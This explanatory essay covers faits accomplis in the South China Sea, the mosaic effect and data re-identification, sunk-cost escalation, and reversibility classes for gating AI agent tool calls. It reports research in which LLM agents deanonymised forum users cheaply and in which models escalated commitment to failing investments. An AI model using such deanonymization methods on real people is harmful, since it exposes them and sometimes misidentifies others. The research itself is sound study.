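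This ratio of nearly nine to one compares how often each method gained land, not how often it succeeded when tried. The first count treats an empty islet and a province as one seizure each, and the second leaves out private threats. Altman has since extended his data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*. That total covers conquest more broadly, so it does not simply update the 112.

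*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) finds that before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then occupied large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war, increasingly choosing places with few people and no garrison. Sometimes they misjudge the response, as in 1982, when Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands without expecting Britain to fight for them. About 900 people died in the war that followed. According to New Books Network, Altman shows that such miscalculations set off many of the wars since 1945.

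States sometimes seize small areas without carefully estimating what their opponents will tolerate. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of the land largely fails to explain the escalation of territorial disputes since 1945. They think the seizures often stem from the career incentives of military officers, who gain from being seen to take territory. Such an officer may take a small area only because his unit can't hold a larger one.

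### Mischief Reef

Mischief Reef, about 240 km from the Philippine island of Palawan, was naturally under water at high tide. In early 1995 the Philippines discovered that China had built huts on stilts there, which China described as shelters for fishermen. Removing the huts would have been a small job for a navy, and that spring Philippine forces destroyed Chinese markers on other reefs nearby. But Chinese vessels were guarding Mischief Reef, and the Philippines had one of the region's weaker navies. The United States, a Philippine ally, had left its last bases in the country in 1992 and took no position on who owned the reef. The Philippine government protested and left the huts standing.

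The National Interest's *South China Sea* suggests that whether a state retakes lost land immediately or waits depends on how valuable the land is and how visible the loss is. In 1995, Mischief Reef had little obvious value, and hardly anyone had seen the Chinese arrive.

In late 1998 China began replacing the huts with concrete buildings. The next year the Philippines created its own fait accompli by running an old navy ship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground on nearby Second Thomas Shoal and leaving marines aboard. In 2012 Chinese and Philippine ships faced each other for weeks at Scarborough Shoal, further north. American officials believed they had arranged for both sides to leave. The Philippine ships left, but the Chinese ships stayed, and China denies having agreed to withdraw them. The Philippines could have sent its ships back, but it would probably have needed American warships to support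 them.

Between late 2013 and 2015, Chinese dredgers created about 13 square kilometres of land on seven reefs, including Mischief. This period was probably the last good chance for outsiders to stop the project without attacking a military base. The work was slow and clearly visible in satellite photographs, but only the United States had a navy strong enough to obstruct the dredgers, and it would have had to risk a clash with China over piles of sand. In October 2015, when most of the dredging was over, the United States sent a destroyer past one of the new islands to assert its right to sail there.

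In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled that Mischief Reef lay in waters where the Philippines had exclusive economic rights and that China's construction there was unlawful. China rejected the ruling, which the tribunal had no power to enforce. The tribunal also found that China had irreparably damaged the marine environment and destroyed evidence of the reefs' natural condition. Even if China withdrew completely, much of the damage would therefore remain, and nobody could fully establish what condition the reefs should be restored to.

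The American commander in the region said that China had fully militarised at least three of the islands, including Mischief, by March 2022. China could still dismantle its base there, but any other country would have to attack the base to remove it. China has also kept up the pressure at Scarborough Shoal, where it announced a nature reserve in September 2025. Vietnam, another claimant, has also been enlarging its outposts in the Spratly Islands since 2021.

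*China, Faits Accomplis and the Contest for East Asia* argues that rising states turn to faits accomplis as relative power shifts, even though doing so makes war more likely. On that account, China could have taken each step at Mischief Reef when its growing strength made that step possible, without having planned the airfield when it built the huts.

### Tripwires

A *tripwire* is a small force that a state stations in an attacker's path so that any attack will draw in larger forces. It cannot win the battle, but it means the defender loses more by giving way. If the defender in the ten-slice example would lose soldiers and prestige worth another 20 by giving way, it would fight even for a slice worth 10.

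In slides published by NSI (2018), an American research company, Altman says tripwires are often the best policy tool for deterring faits accomplis. He cites West Berlin, which the Soviet army never attacked, even though the roughly 12,000 American, British and French troops there could not have held out for long. But he warns that deploying a tripwire can itself provoke the other side. Troops from a local ally may not be enough to deter an attack, and American troops may not be worth the risk and expense.

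Dan Reiter and Paul Poast are more sceptical in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), arguing that small forces often fail to deter because they cannot stop an attacker from winning quickly, and because the deaths of a few soldiers do not oblige a government to go to war. An attacker can also try to avoid killing anyone. Fewer than a hundred Royal Marines were defending the Falklands in 1982, and the Argentine invasion force, under orders to avoid British casualties, captured them without killing any. Britain fought anyway, so the marines had failed to deter an attack even though Britain was willing to fight for the islands.

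The *Sierra Madre* is also a tripwire, because it is still a commissioned navy ship and the United States has said that an armed attack on such a ship would trigger its defence treaty. China has not stormed the ship, but it has repeatedly obstructed the boats that supply it. Schelling explains that an opponent might prefer this approach because cutting off supplies does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so the defender never faces a sudden act to which it must respond.

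### Declared thresholds and unpredictable ones

A state can also announce what it will fight over. In slides for NSI, Altman calls a clear declared policy "no panacea". *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) finds that red lines with grey areas are especially vulnerable to faits accomplis. Making the line more precise removes the grey area but lets the rival see how much it can safely take. In May 2024 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, said that a deliberate act that killed a Filipino would be very close to an act of war. The next month, Chinese coast guard crews carrying knives and axes rammed and boarded Philippine supply boats at Second Thomas Shoal. A Filipino sailor lost a thumb, but nobody died. It isn't clear whether China deliberately stayed below the threshold.

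A monthly check in the benefits office would at least have caught any step that happened to be too large. But a rival state that knows the limit can keep every step below it, so checking each step may catch nothing. The defender could instead set a limit on the total loss since a fixed date. When the rival reaches that limit, though, the defender still has to start a fight over one small piece of territory, and its allies may wonder why this piece matters more than the last.

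Schelling suggested that a state that cannot respond reliably to every violation might benefit from a reputation for occasionally being unreasonable. Suppose the defender in the original example always fights for slices worth more than 15 and has a one in five chance of fighting over any smaller one. The rival's chance of taking ten slices without a fight is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Larger slices would mean fewer risks, but the rival would still need at least seven to keep each one below 15, and its chance of taking them all without a fight would be about 21%. But to keep this threat credible, the defender must sometimes go to war over a slice it does not consider worth a war.

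## Why can harmless disclosures add up to one that cannot be withdrawn?

China could still dismantle its base at Mischief Reef, but nobody can take back what readers have learned. Deleting an article only keeps it from people who haven't read it yet, and the publisher usually can't tell who has.

Suppose a nurse writes an anonymous blog about her hospital. In March she reveals that she is a nurse in a particular town with 60,000 residents, 600 of them nurses. In May she mentions her twins, and only ten of the town's nurses have twins. In July she complains about choir practice, and only one of those ten sings in a choir. Each fact alone fits hundreds of people in the town, but together they fit only her. Deleting the July post before anyone reads it would still leave ten candidates, but a colleague who has already read it can identify her even after she deletes it.

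This is the *mosaic effect*, in which separately harmless pieces of information reveal something sensitive when combined. The harm of a disclosure is hard to judge at the time because it depends on what readers already know and on what anyone publishes later. For example, even if the nurse never mentions the choir, the choir might post a photograph of its members.

### The mosaic argument in American courts

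The Freedom of Information Act requires US federal agencies to release their records to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. Agencies have often refused requests by arguing that an enemy could combine a harmless-looking record with others. According to Just Security, the government has used this argument increasingly since the attacks of September 2001.

In a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *sum of its parts*, David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, criticised courts for accepting the argument that a harmless fact should stay secret because it could become dangerous in combination with others. He agreed that this can happen, but an agency can say it about almost any fact. The agency need not identify the enemy or the other facts, so the person asking for the record has nothing specific to disprove. Pozen thought this made the argument attractive to agencies whose case for secrecy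 was weak.

Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole category of deportation hearings that had traditionally been open. The court accepted this without looking at individual hearings, and said it could not see the mosaic for itself. Pozen knew of only one freedom of information case in which the argument had failed. In that case, a reporter had asked for summary figures on the FBI's use of warrants that let it search a place without immediately telling the target. The court made its own assessment of the danger and ordered the government to release the figures.

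The interviewer suggested that intelligence agencies are the best judges of what an enemy could piece together. Pozen replied that courts should defer to plausible claims but still reject unrealistic ones. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) calls the idea that harmless facts can reveal more when combined uncontroversial as a fact, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. To judge such an argument, a court would need an estimate of how much a particular set of facts reveals. Researchers have produced such estimates for personal data.

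### How few facts identify a person

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes how someone could put names to medical records by matching them with a voter list. Both contained each person's ZIP code (the American postcode), birth date and sex. The list had 54,805 voters, but five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birth dates make 5 × 2 × 36,500 = 365,000 combinations. If voters were spread randomly across these, about 86% would have a combination that no other voter shared.

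Using 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that the three facts were probably enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Her estimate drops to 53% with a town instead of a ZIP code and to 18% with a county, according to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. Golle repeated the exercise with 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got a lower figure for ZIP codes, 63%.

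Someone who is unique in this sense stays anonymous only until somebody finds a list with names on it. Sweeney later tested this on volunteers for the Personal Genome Project, who had shared their DNA data without their names. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers Sweeney reviewed had given all three facts. She used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them (42%). The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

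### What language models can piece together

Sweeney could match her lists because they had columns in common. Much of what people reveal online is in ordinary prose, and connecting it to a name used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do the same work. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, an agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and gave the wrong name for 25. Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per person.

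Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most. They also tried transcripts that were meant to be anonymous. Anthropic, an AI company, had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. The researcher Li had earlier tried to identify 24 of the scientists and found 6. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 who had discussed their past research and judged that their agent had identified 9, though neither their result nor Li's can be fully checked.

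Another of their tests measured how identification improves as harmless facts accumulate. The researchers split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles per user, then tried to match the halves. They set the system to guess only when it was confident enough for 90% of its guesses to be right. It matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

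A human investigator would also recognise the signals in these posts, but using them has become much cheaper. Someone who wrote under a false name in 2015 may have judged the risk correctly at the time and still be exposed now, even if they have posted nothing since. People who didn't write the posts are at risk too, because about one in ten of the names that the agent gave in the Hacker News test belonged to the wrong person.

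### Rebuilding a database from its totals

An organisation that publishes only totals can still reveal individual figures. Suppose a firm will not reveal any manager's salary but will give the total for any two of its three managers. Ann and Bob earn £70,000 between them, Bob and Cara £80,000, and Ann and Cara £90,000. No single total reveals a salary, but anyone with all three can add the first and last and subtract the second to get twice Ann's salary. Ann therefore earns £40,000, Bob £30,000 and Cara £50,000.

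Enough answers about groups can reveal individuals' secrets even if each answer is slightly wrong. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim analysed a database that holds one secret yes or no for each of n people and reports roughly how many yeses there are in any chosen group. They proved that if every answer is off by much less than √n, someone who asks about enough random groups can work out nearly all the secrets. The number of questions needed grows only a little faster than n. For 10,000 people √n is 100, so errors of two or three would give hardly any protection. To protect the secrets, the organisation has to make its answers less accurate or give fewer of them.

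### The Census Bureau attacks its own tables

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. Before making the tables, it swapped some households between places to protect their privacy. It assumed that tables made from the resulting records were safe to publish, though it considered the records themselves too sensitive to release except as a 10% sample, with no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people.

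Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that assumption with 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table lists that person's race as white, another lists a man aged 25 to 29, and a third lists him as not Hispanic. For larger blocks, a computer searched for individual records that would produce every published total. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records, with ages in 38 groups, was possible. When the researchers left out two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people living in such blocks fell to 83 million. Including those two sets, which mostly repeated information about race, therefore exposed the records of another 14 million people.

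These records have no names. To learn someone's race and ethnicity from them, an attacker needs an outside list that gives the person's name, address, sex and age.

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected to an earlier account of the test because the bureau had not worked out how often guessing would succeed. The bureau had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed people matched someone on the same block in age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated blocks and found that a randomly chosen age and sex would match someone on the block 52.6% of the time. When they also assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block, they expected 40.9% to match on all four characteristics by chance. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar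 (2022) objected separately that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables.

Abowd and colleagues answer Muralidhar for the 97 million people whose blocks have only one possible reconstruction. But they concede a good deal about guessing. When they used commercial lists from around 2010, the reconstruction gave the right race and ethnicity for 68 million people, while assuming that everyone belonged to the most common group on their block gave the right answer for 76 million.

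But guessing fails for the people who are most exposed. Suppose nine residents of a block are white and the tenth is Asian. Anyone who assumes that all ten are white will be right about the nine, even if any one of them never filled in a census form. The tenth person's race becomes known only because that person answered the census. Within the fully reconstructed blocks, Abowd and colleagues could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours and were each the only person of their age group and sex on the block.

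So the bureau was right that its tables exposed some people's answers, even though the headline match rates proved little, as the critics said. The 3.4 million are about 1% of the population. Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that anyone would go to this trouble to learn facts as mild as age and race. Abowd and colleagues reply that they used race only as an illustration, and that other census tables could expose an adopted child or a household with more people than its lease allows.

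### Counting what each release gives away

*Differential privacy* is a way to limit what published results can reveal about any one person, however many other facts a reader has. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. The publisher adds random noise to each result, so that almost the same results would be likely if one person's record were different. Formally, a method M has a privacy loss of at most ε (epsilon) if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

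P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Seeing the result can therefore multiply a reader's odds that the true database is D rather than D′ by at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, this limit is about 1.1. For a simple count, the publisher can meet it by adding random noise that shifts the count by about ten people on average, up or down.

If the noise in each release is independent, the limits on how much the odds can change multiply. Since e^a × e^b = e^(a+b), the losses add. Fifty releases at 0.1 have a total loss of up to 5, so they can multiply the odds by up to e⁵, or about 148. Suppose a neighbour knows everyone else's record and thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain man's record shows an illness. One release can raise that estimate to at most 1.1%, but fifty can raise it to as high as 60%.

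That total assumes the worst case, in which every release points the same way. More often, some releases raise the neighbour's suspicion and others lower it. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove a tighter limit, known as advanced composition. Apart from a small failure probability δ, the total loss from k releases is at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For fifty releases at 0.1, with δ at one in a million, this gives 3.717 + 0.526, or about 4.24. The limit on the odds is then about 70, and the neighbour's estimate stays below about 42% unless the one-in-a-million failure occurs. The improvement over simple addition grows with the number of releases. For 500 releases, the formula gives about 17, compared with 50 by simple addition. For ten, it gives 1.77, which is higher than the simple total of 1, but the publisher can use whichever limit is lower.

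Withdrawing a release does not reduce the total privacy loss, because somebody may have kept a copy, so the publisher has to plan for the whole sequence before the first release. To keep the sum of the losses from fifty releases at 1, each release can use only 0.02, and the noise in a count then averages fifty people instead of ten. An error of that size would hardly matter in a city of 100,000, but it would make a count for a village of eighty useless.

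### Setting and resetting the budget

A *privacy budget* is the highest total loss that an organisation will allow, and the theory does not determine how high it should be. For the 2020 census data that states use to draw voting districts, the Census Bureau chose 17.14 for its tables about people and a further 2.47 for housing. Since e^17.14 is about 28 million, the formal guarantee rules out very little. The tables may still protect people, because ε is only an upper limit on the loss. Abowd and colleagues found that the 2020 system defeated attacks based on reconstruction. But they tested only some attacks, whereas a small ε would also have limited attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

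An organisation that collects data every day will use up any fixed privacy budget, and must then stop or start a new one. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues calculated that Apple's system for collecting usage data from Mac computers allowed a privacy loss of up to 16 a day and renewed this budget daily, so the limit after 30 days was 480. Apple disputed their analysis. Renewing the budget daily is reasonable for facts that change each day, such as which words somebody typed. It makes much less sense for a home address, because each day's reports can add to what a reader knows about it.

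In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the use of noise in all new statistical products. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) tells the bureau to rely instead on *coarsening*, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or using wider age groups. The bureau may also withhold figures as a last resort. According to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a department spokesperson said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but gave no examples when asked.

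Noise makes statistics less accurate, and Ruggles and Van Riper had warned that it would harm research on places below the state level. But without noise, the bureau will have to publish less about small places. Abowd, its former chief scientist, told the same reporters that he was pretty sure most political mapmakers would find the coarsened data unusable. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) promises that in mid-2027 the bureau will release a sample of what the 2030 census data might look like.

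Reducing the detail in each table does not limit what the tables reveal together. If one table gives the number of people over 85 in a county, and another gives the number in the same county outside one village, subtraction gives the number in the village. Vadhan, who advised the bureau on differential privacy, says in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* that people can often reverse engineer coarsened and withheld figures. The order requires a legal evaluation of each product before publication. It sets no limit on the combined disclosure, though the bureau could set one itself. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, which would let the bureau add noise to new tables but not to the exact figures people had already downloaded.

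## Why do people carry on when they could still turn back?

Unlike a disclosure, a failing project is often easy to reverse at first, but the people in charge may keep it going anyway. Suppose that in March the benefits office's new system makes more mistakes than the caseworkers did. Going back would take a week. But the director chose the system and told her minister it would work, so she buys an upgrade and waits for better figures. By the time she gives up, her most experienced caseworkers have left. Their departure makes the change irreversible, and her reluctance gave it time to happen.

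A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort that somebody has spent and cannot recover. According to standard economic theory, they should ignore it because it is the same whether they continue or stop. *Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in, or because one chose it. In *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, Staw (1981) describes how this can become a cycle. After a setback, people can often hope to recover their losses by committing more, and if that fails, they have more to recover.

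### Staw's experiment

Five years earlier, Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research. Others read that a different executive had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other. They then divided another $20 million between the two.

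Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division between $8 million and $10 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people invest more to show that they were right the first time.

The result has not replicated reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of the task to 365 people. Participants invested more in whichever division had done better, regardless of who had chosen it. The researchers left out a step in which Staw's responsible students justified their first choice in writing, which may have weakened the effect. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports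 partial support for Staw. Białek and colleagues recount that earlier attempts found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in marketing, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

Even where the effect appears, self-justification may not be the cause. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, in *Preference-based escalation*, point out that people who chose a division usually preferred it, whereas some of those who inherited the choice would have picked the other one. A student who chose the failing division might therefore give it more money because she still thinks it is the better investment, even if she feels no need to justify her choice.

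Responsibility is only one of many proposed causes. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) reviewed more than 35 years of research on these causes and compared the competing theories using meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies.

### Theatre tickets and unfinished planes

Sunk costs might influence people who have nothing to justify. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested this on the first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre in Ohio. They randomly charged some the full $15 and gave others a discount of $2 or $7. They dropped six people who had bought tickets as couples. Those who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets over the first five plays, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

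This famous study is weaker than its reputation. Each group had fewer than twenty people, and Arkes and Blumer tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted. A test for a difference in either direction would not have reached the usual 5% threshold. But the fading effect fits later evidence. Across 98 pooled estimates, people tend to honour sunk costs, but the effect weakens with time when they are deciding whether to use something they have already paid for.

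Arkes and Blumer found a much larger effect in a questionnaire about an aircraft company whose rival had begun selling a faster, cheaper plane that radar could not detect. When the company had already spent all but the last 10% of a $10 million budget on its own version, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the rest to finish it. When the company had spent nothing and could build such a plane for $1 million, only 10 of 60 said they would do so.

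The students might have assumed that a $1 million plane would be worse than a $10 million one, so Arkes and Blumer asked another group about a new plane costing $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 said yes. But that group would have to spend ten times as much for a plane as the group finishing the old project. Neither comparison holds both the plane's quality and the remaining cost constant. In 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the money spent and the degree of completion separately, and found that completion mattered but the money spent had little effect.

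One explanation for the sunk cost effect, which Arkes and Blumer take from the economist Richard Thaler, is that each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that losing x dollars causes √x units of pain. Going to a football game in a blizzard is as unpleasant as losing $4, which is 2 units of pain, and watching the game gives 2 units of pleasure. Someone with a free ticket is therefore indifferent between going and staying at home. Someone who paid $12 for her ticket feels √12, or about 3.46, units of pain if she stays at home. Going raises her total loss to the equivalent of $16, which is 4 units of pain, but the pleasure of the game reduces that to 2, so she goes.

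Arkes and Blumer argue that people carry on because they dislike seeming wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three of Arkes's later studies of this idea and reproduced the findings of two.

*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2021) also provides evidence from choices with real consequences. People worked to earn a lottery, then could swap it for a clearly better one. Twenty-three percent kept the worse lottery. About a third of this effect came from people valuing things more because they own them, and the rest is consistent with a sunk cost effect.

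### When carrying on is right

A town expects a bridge to be worth $50 million and to cost $40 million. After it has spent the $40 million, the engineers say finishing will take $40 million more. If the town stops, it loses $40 million, but if it finishes, it will have paid $80 million for a bridge worth $50 million, a loss of $30 million. It should finish, even though it should never have started. If finishing took $55 million more, the loss would be $45 million, and stopping would be better.

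Now suppose the town spends the second $40 million and the engineers ask for a third. By the same reasoning the town should continue, and this could happen any number of times. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues describe a model that also produces escalation without any errors in decision-making. The town should ignore the money it has spent, but it should take into account that the earlier estimates were wrong. If p is the chance that the next $40 million finishes the bridge, spending it is worthwhile only if 50p is more than 40, so p must be above 80%. Engineers who have been wrong twice probably don't deserve that much confidence.

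In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), the economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon defend people who take sunk costs into account, partly because past effort can carry information. If a woman knows that her key is in one of the ten drawers of her desk, the first has a 10% chance of containing it. After she has found eight empty, the ninth has a 50% chance, so her failures are a reason to keep looking. But if she began with only an even chance that the key was in the desk at all, eight empty drawers reduce that chance to about 17%, which should discourage her.

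McAfee and colleagues also argue that limited money and time can justify persistence, since someone who has spent most of their savings on one project may be unable to start another. Finally, they argue that persistence can protect a person's reputation, because partners may avoid someone who gives up easily.

*Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) supports the point about reputation with three preregistered experiments on 3,888 people. Observers entrusted 29% more money to decision-makers who had escalated their commitment than to those who had backed out. The trust was reasonable, because those who had escalated later returned 15% more. But in an organisation, a manager who persists may gain the good reputation while shareholders or taxpayers pay for the project.

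### The Shoreham nuclear plant

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear power station at Shoreham, New York, which it expected to cost $75 million. Ross and Staw (1993) report in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* that the cost rose to more than $5 billion over the next 23 years, and that the company abandoned the plant before it began regular operation. They use the case to support a model in which the main reasons for continuing shift from the project's economics to the personal and social stakes of those in charge, and then to organisational and political pressures.

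At first the economic case for Shoreham looked good. Demand for electricity on Long Island was growing quickly, and nuclear power was expected to be cheap. The company burned a lot of oil, so the rise in oil prices in 1973 made the plant look even better.

By the end of the 1970s, demand was growing more slowly and the estimated cost had passed $1 billion. The company's executives had spent more than a decade defending the plant to shareholders, regulators and local opponents. Cancelling it would have meant publicly admitting a very expensive mistake.

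In 1983 Suffolk County declared that it could not safely evacuate residents after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The federal government wanted the plant to open, partly because a local veto might threaten other reactors. Shoreham had also become such a large part of its owner's assets that writing it off without compensation could have bankrupted the company. The dispute was now about electricity, authority over nuclear power and the company's survival.

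Some of this persistence made sense. By the mid-1980s the plant was nearly complete, and like the town with its half-built bridge, the company could compare a fairly small remaining cost with the value of a working power station. It is harder to explain why the company didn't stop in the 1970s, when much more of the money was still unspent.

The company gave up the plant in 1989 under an agreement with New York State. It sold the plant to a state agency for $1, and the state let it raise electricity prices to recover much of its investment. The company accepted reversal once its customers were paying for most of it. But the site could not simply return to its earlier condition, because low-power tests in 1985 had made the reactor radioactive.

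### Stopping rules and new decision-makers

One remedy is to decide in advance when to stop. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw tested several ways of reducing escalation. One was to set minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if missed. Another was to judge managers on how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one failed attempt to replicate the work. That attempt tested the second method, so it leaves open whether targets help.

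A badly chosen stopping rule can also waste money. If the town had promised to spend no more than $50 million on its bridge, it would have stopped after $40 million and lost all of it, when finishing for another $40 million would have reduced the loss to $30 million. However, the cap would have saved money if the second estimate had also been wrong. A rule based on missed milestones and the remaining cost would suit the town better, because these are more useful than total spending for deciding whether to continue.

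Another remedy is to give responsibility for later decisions to someone who wasn't responsible for the first. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found conditional support for it.

But a new manager does not always start afresh. *Vicarious Entrapment* finds that successors are more likely to escalate a predecessor's commitments when they feel a psychological connection to that person. Olivola (2018) found in eight experiments with 6,076 participants that people also honour sunk costs incurred by someone else. For example, people were more willing to go on eating a bland cake if someone else had put money and effort into it. William Catacosinos, who became chief executive of Shoreham's owner in 1984, kept trying to open the plant for several years before he agreed to close it.

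### Do language models escalate?

Language models learn from human writing, so they might reproduce this tendency. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini and found the opposite of his result. When the model had chosen the failing division itself, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million, and when someone else had chosen, it gave $5.18 million. After good results, it gave the chosen division about $14 million regardless of who had chosen it. When it acted as an adviser, it never supported an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division.

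*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found practically no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in humans. Changing the story, naming the effect or giving the model a more or less agreeable persona made no difference. The test was fairly easy, though, because the stories said that continuing had poor prospects and stopping would be more cost-effective.

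Earlier spending may influence a model even when its final answers don't show it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev a task from Arkes and Blumer, and all 2,000 responses rejected the investment. But mentioning earlier spending raised the probability that Jev assigned to investing by about 5 to 9 percentage points. In a closer case, a shift of that size could change the decision. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which some older models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

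Barkett and colleagues did produce escalation in o4-mini by giving it a personal stake. They told it to act as a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. His stock options depended on the division, his job was insecure, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. However, the study had no comparison group without these pressures. An executive with those stock options might also favour the division out of self-interest, so the model may simply have been playing the part well.

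They also had pairs of models discuss an investment that had gone badly. Pairs of equals escalated in 249 of 251 trials, compared with 115 of 249 when one model made the decision and the other only advised. However, the published figures are inconsistent. The average share of money going to one division is given as 0.462 in one condition and 0.992 in the other, but as 0.487 overall, when it should be about 0.73. The result would be worrying for organisations that let several AI agents decide together, but it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

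In most of these tests, the prompt describes an earlier investment, so the model has not worked towards anything itself. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players fill fishing nets by collecting sea animals, and can stick with one goal even after another becomes better. Most models differed from people in how committed they were to a goal, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, behaved much as people did on all of the study's three measures.

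## What do step-by-step reversibility checks on AI agents miss?

The director of the benefits office had a month to think about each step, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, may take dozens of steps in a few minutes. Some developers therefore automate the director's question. Each time the agent proposes a *tool call* (a request to another program, such as to delete a file or refund a customer), a checking program estimates how far someone could undo the effect. Calls that are easy to undo go ahead immediately, and the rest wait for a person's approval.

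Checking only some steps saves time and attention, because most of what agents do is look things up. *SABER* (2025) proposes a simpler check that stops an agent only before it changes something outside itself. In its tests, such changes made up 14 to 18% of steps, so asking about them interrupted the user in roughly one turn in six. In simulated customer service, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the task, while extra or missing look-ups had much less effect. This difference is partly due to the tests themselves, which judge success largely by the final state of a database. Still, someone who has to approve every look-up will probably stop reading the requests.

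### Five classes of tool call

Creating a draft and deleting a customer's account both change something, so a reversibility check needs finer distinctions than *SABER* makes. Waghmare and Sufi's November 2026 preprint uses five classes.

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a full record of the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
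| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit approval |

The program looks up the tool in a list and applies rules about the details of the call. It puts any tool it does not recognise in R4. It also puts messages to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete them later, because the recipient may already have read them.

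The list covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. It puts 364 of them (68%) in R0 or R1, where the check requires no approval.

The labels are uncertain, however. The protocol lets toolmakers attach hints to a tool, such as that it only reads data or that it may destroy something. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes, the classes differed from their own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Using the hints would have let through calls that the list stops for approval for 20 tools, and stopped calls that the list lets through for 41. The hints also cannot mark an action as compensable, so converting them never gives R2.

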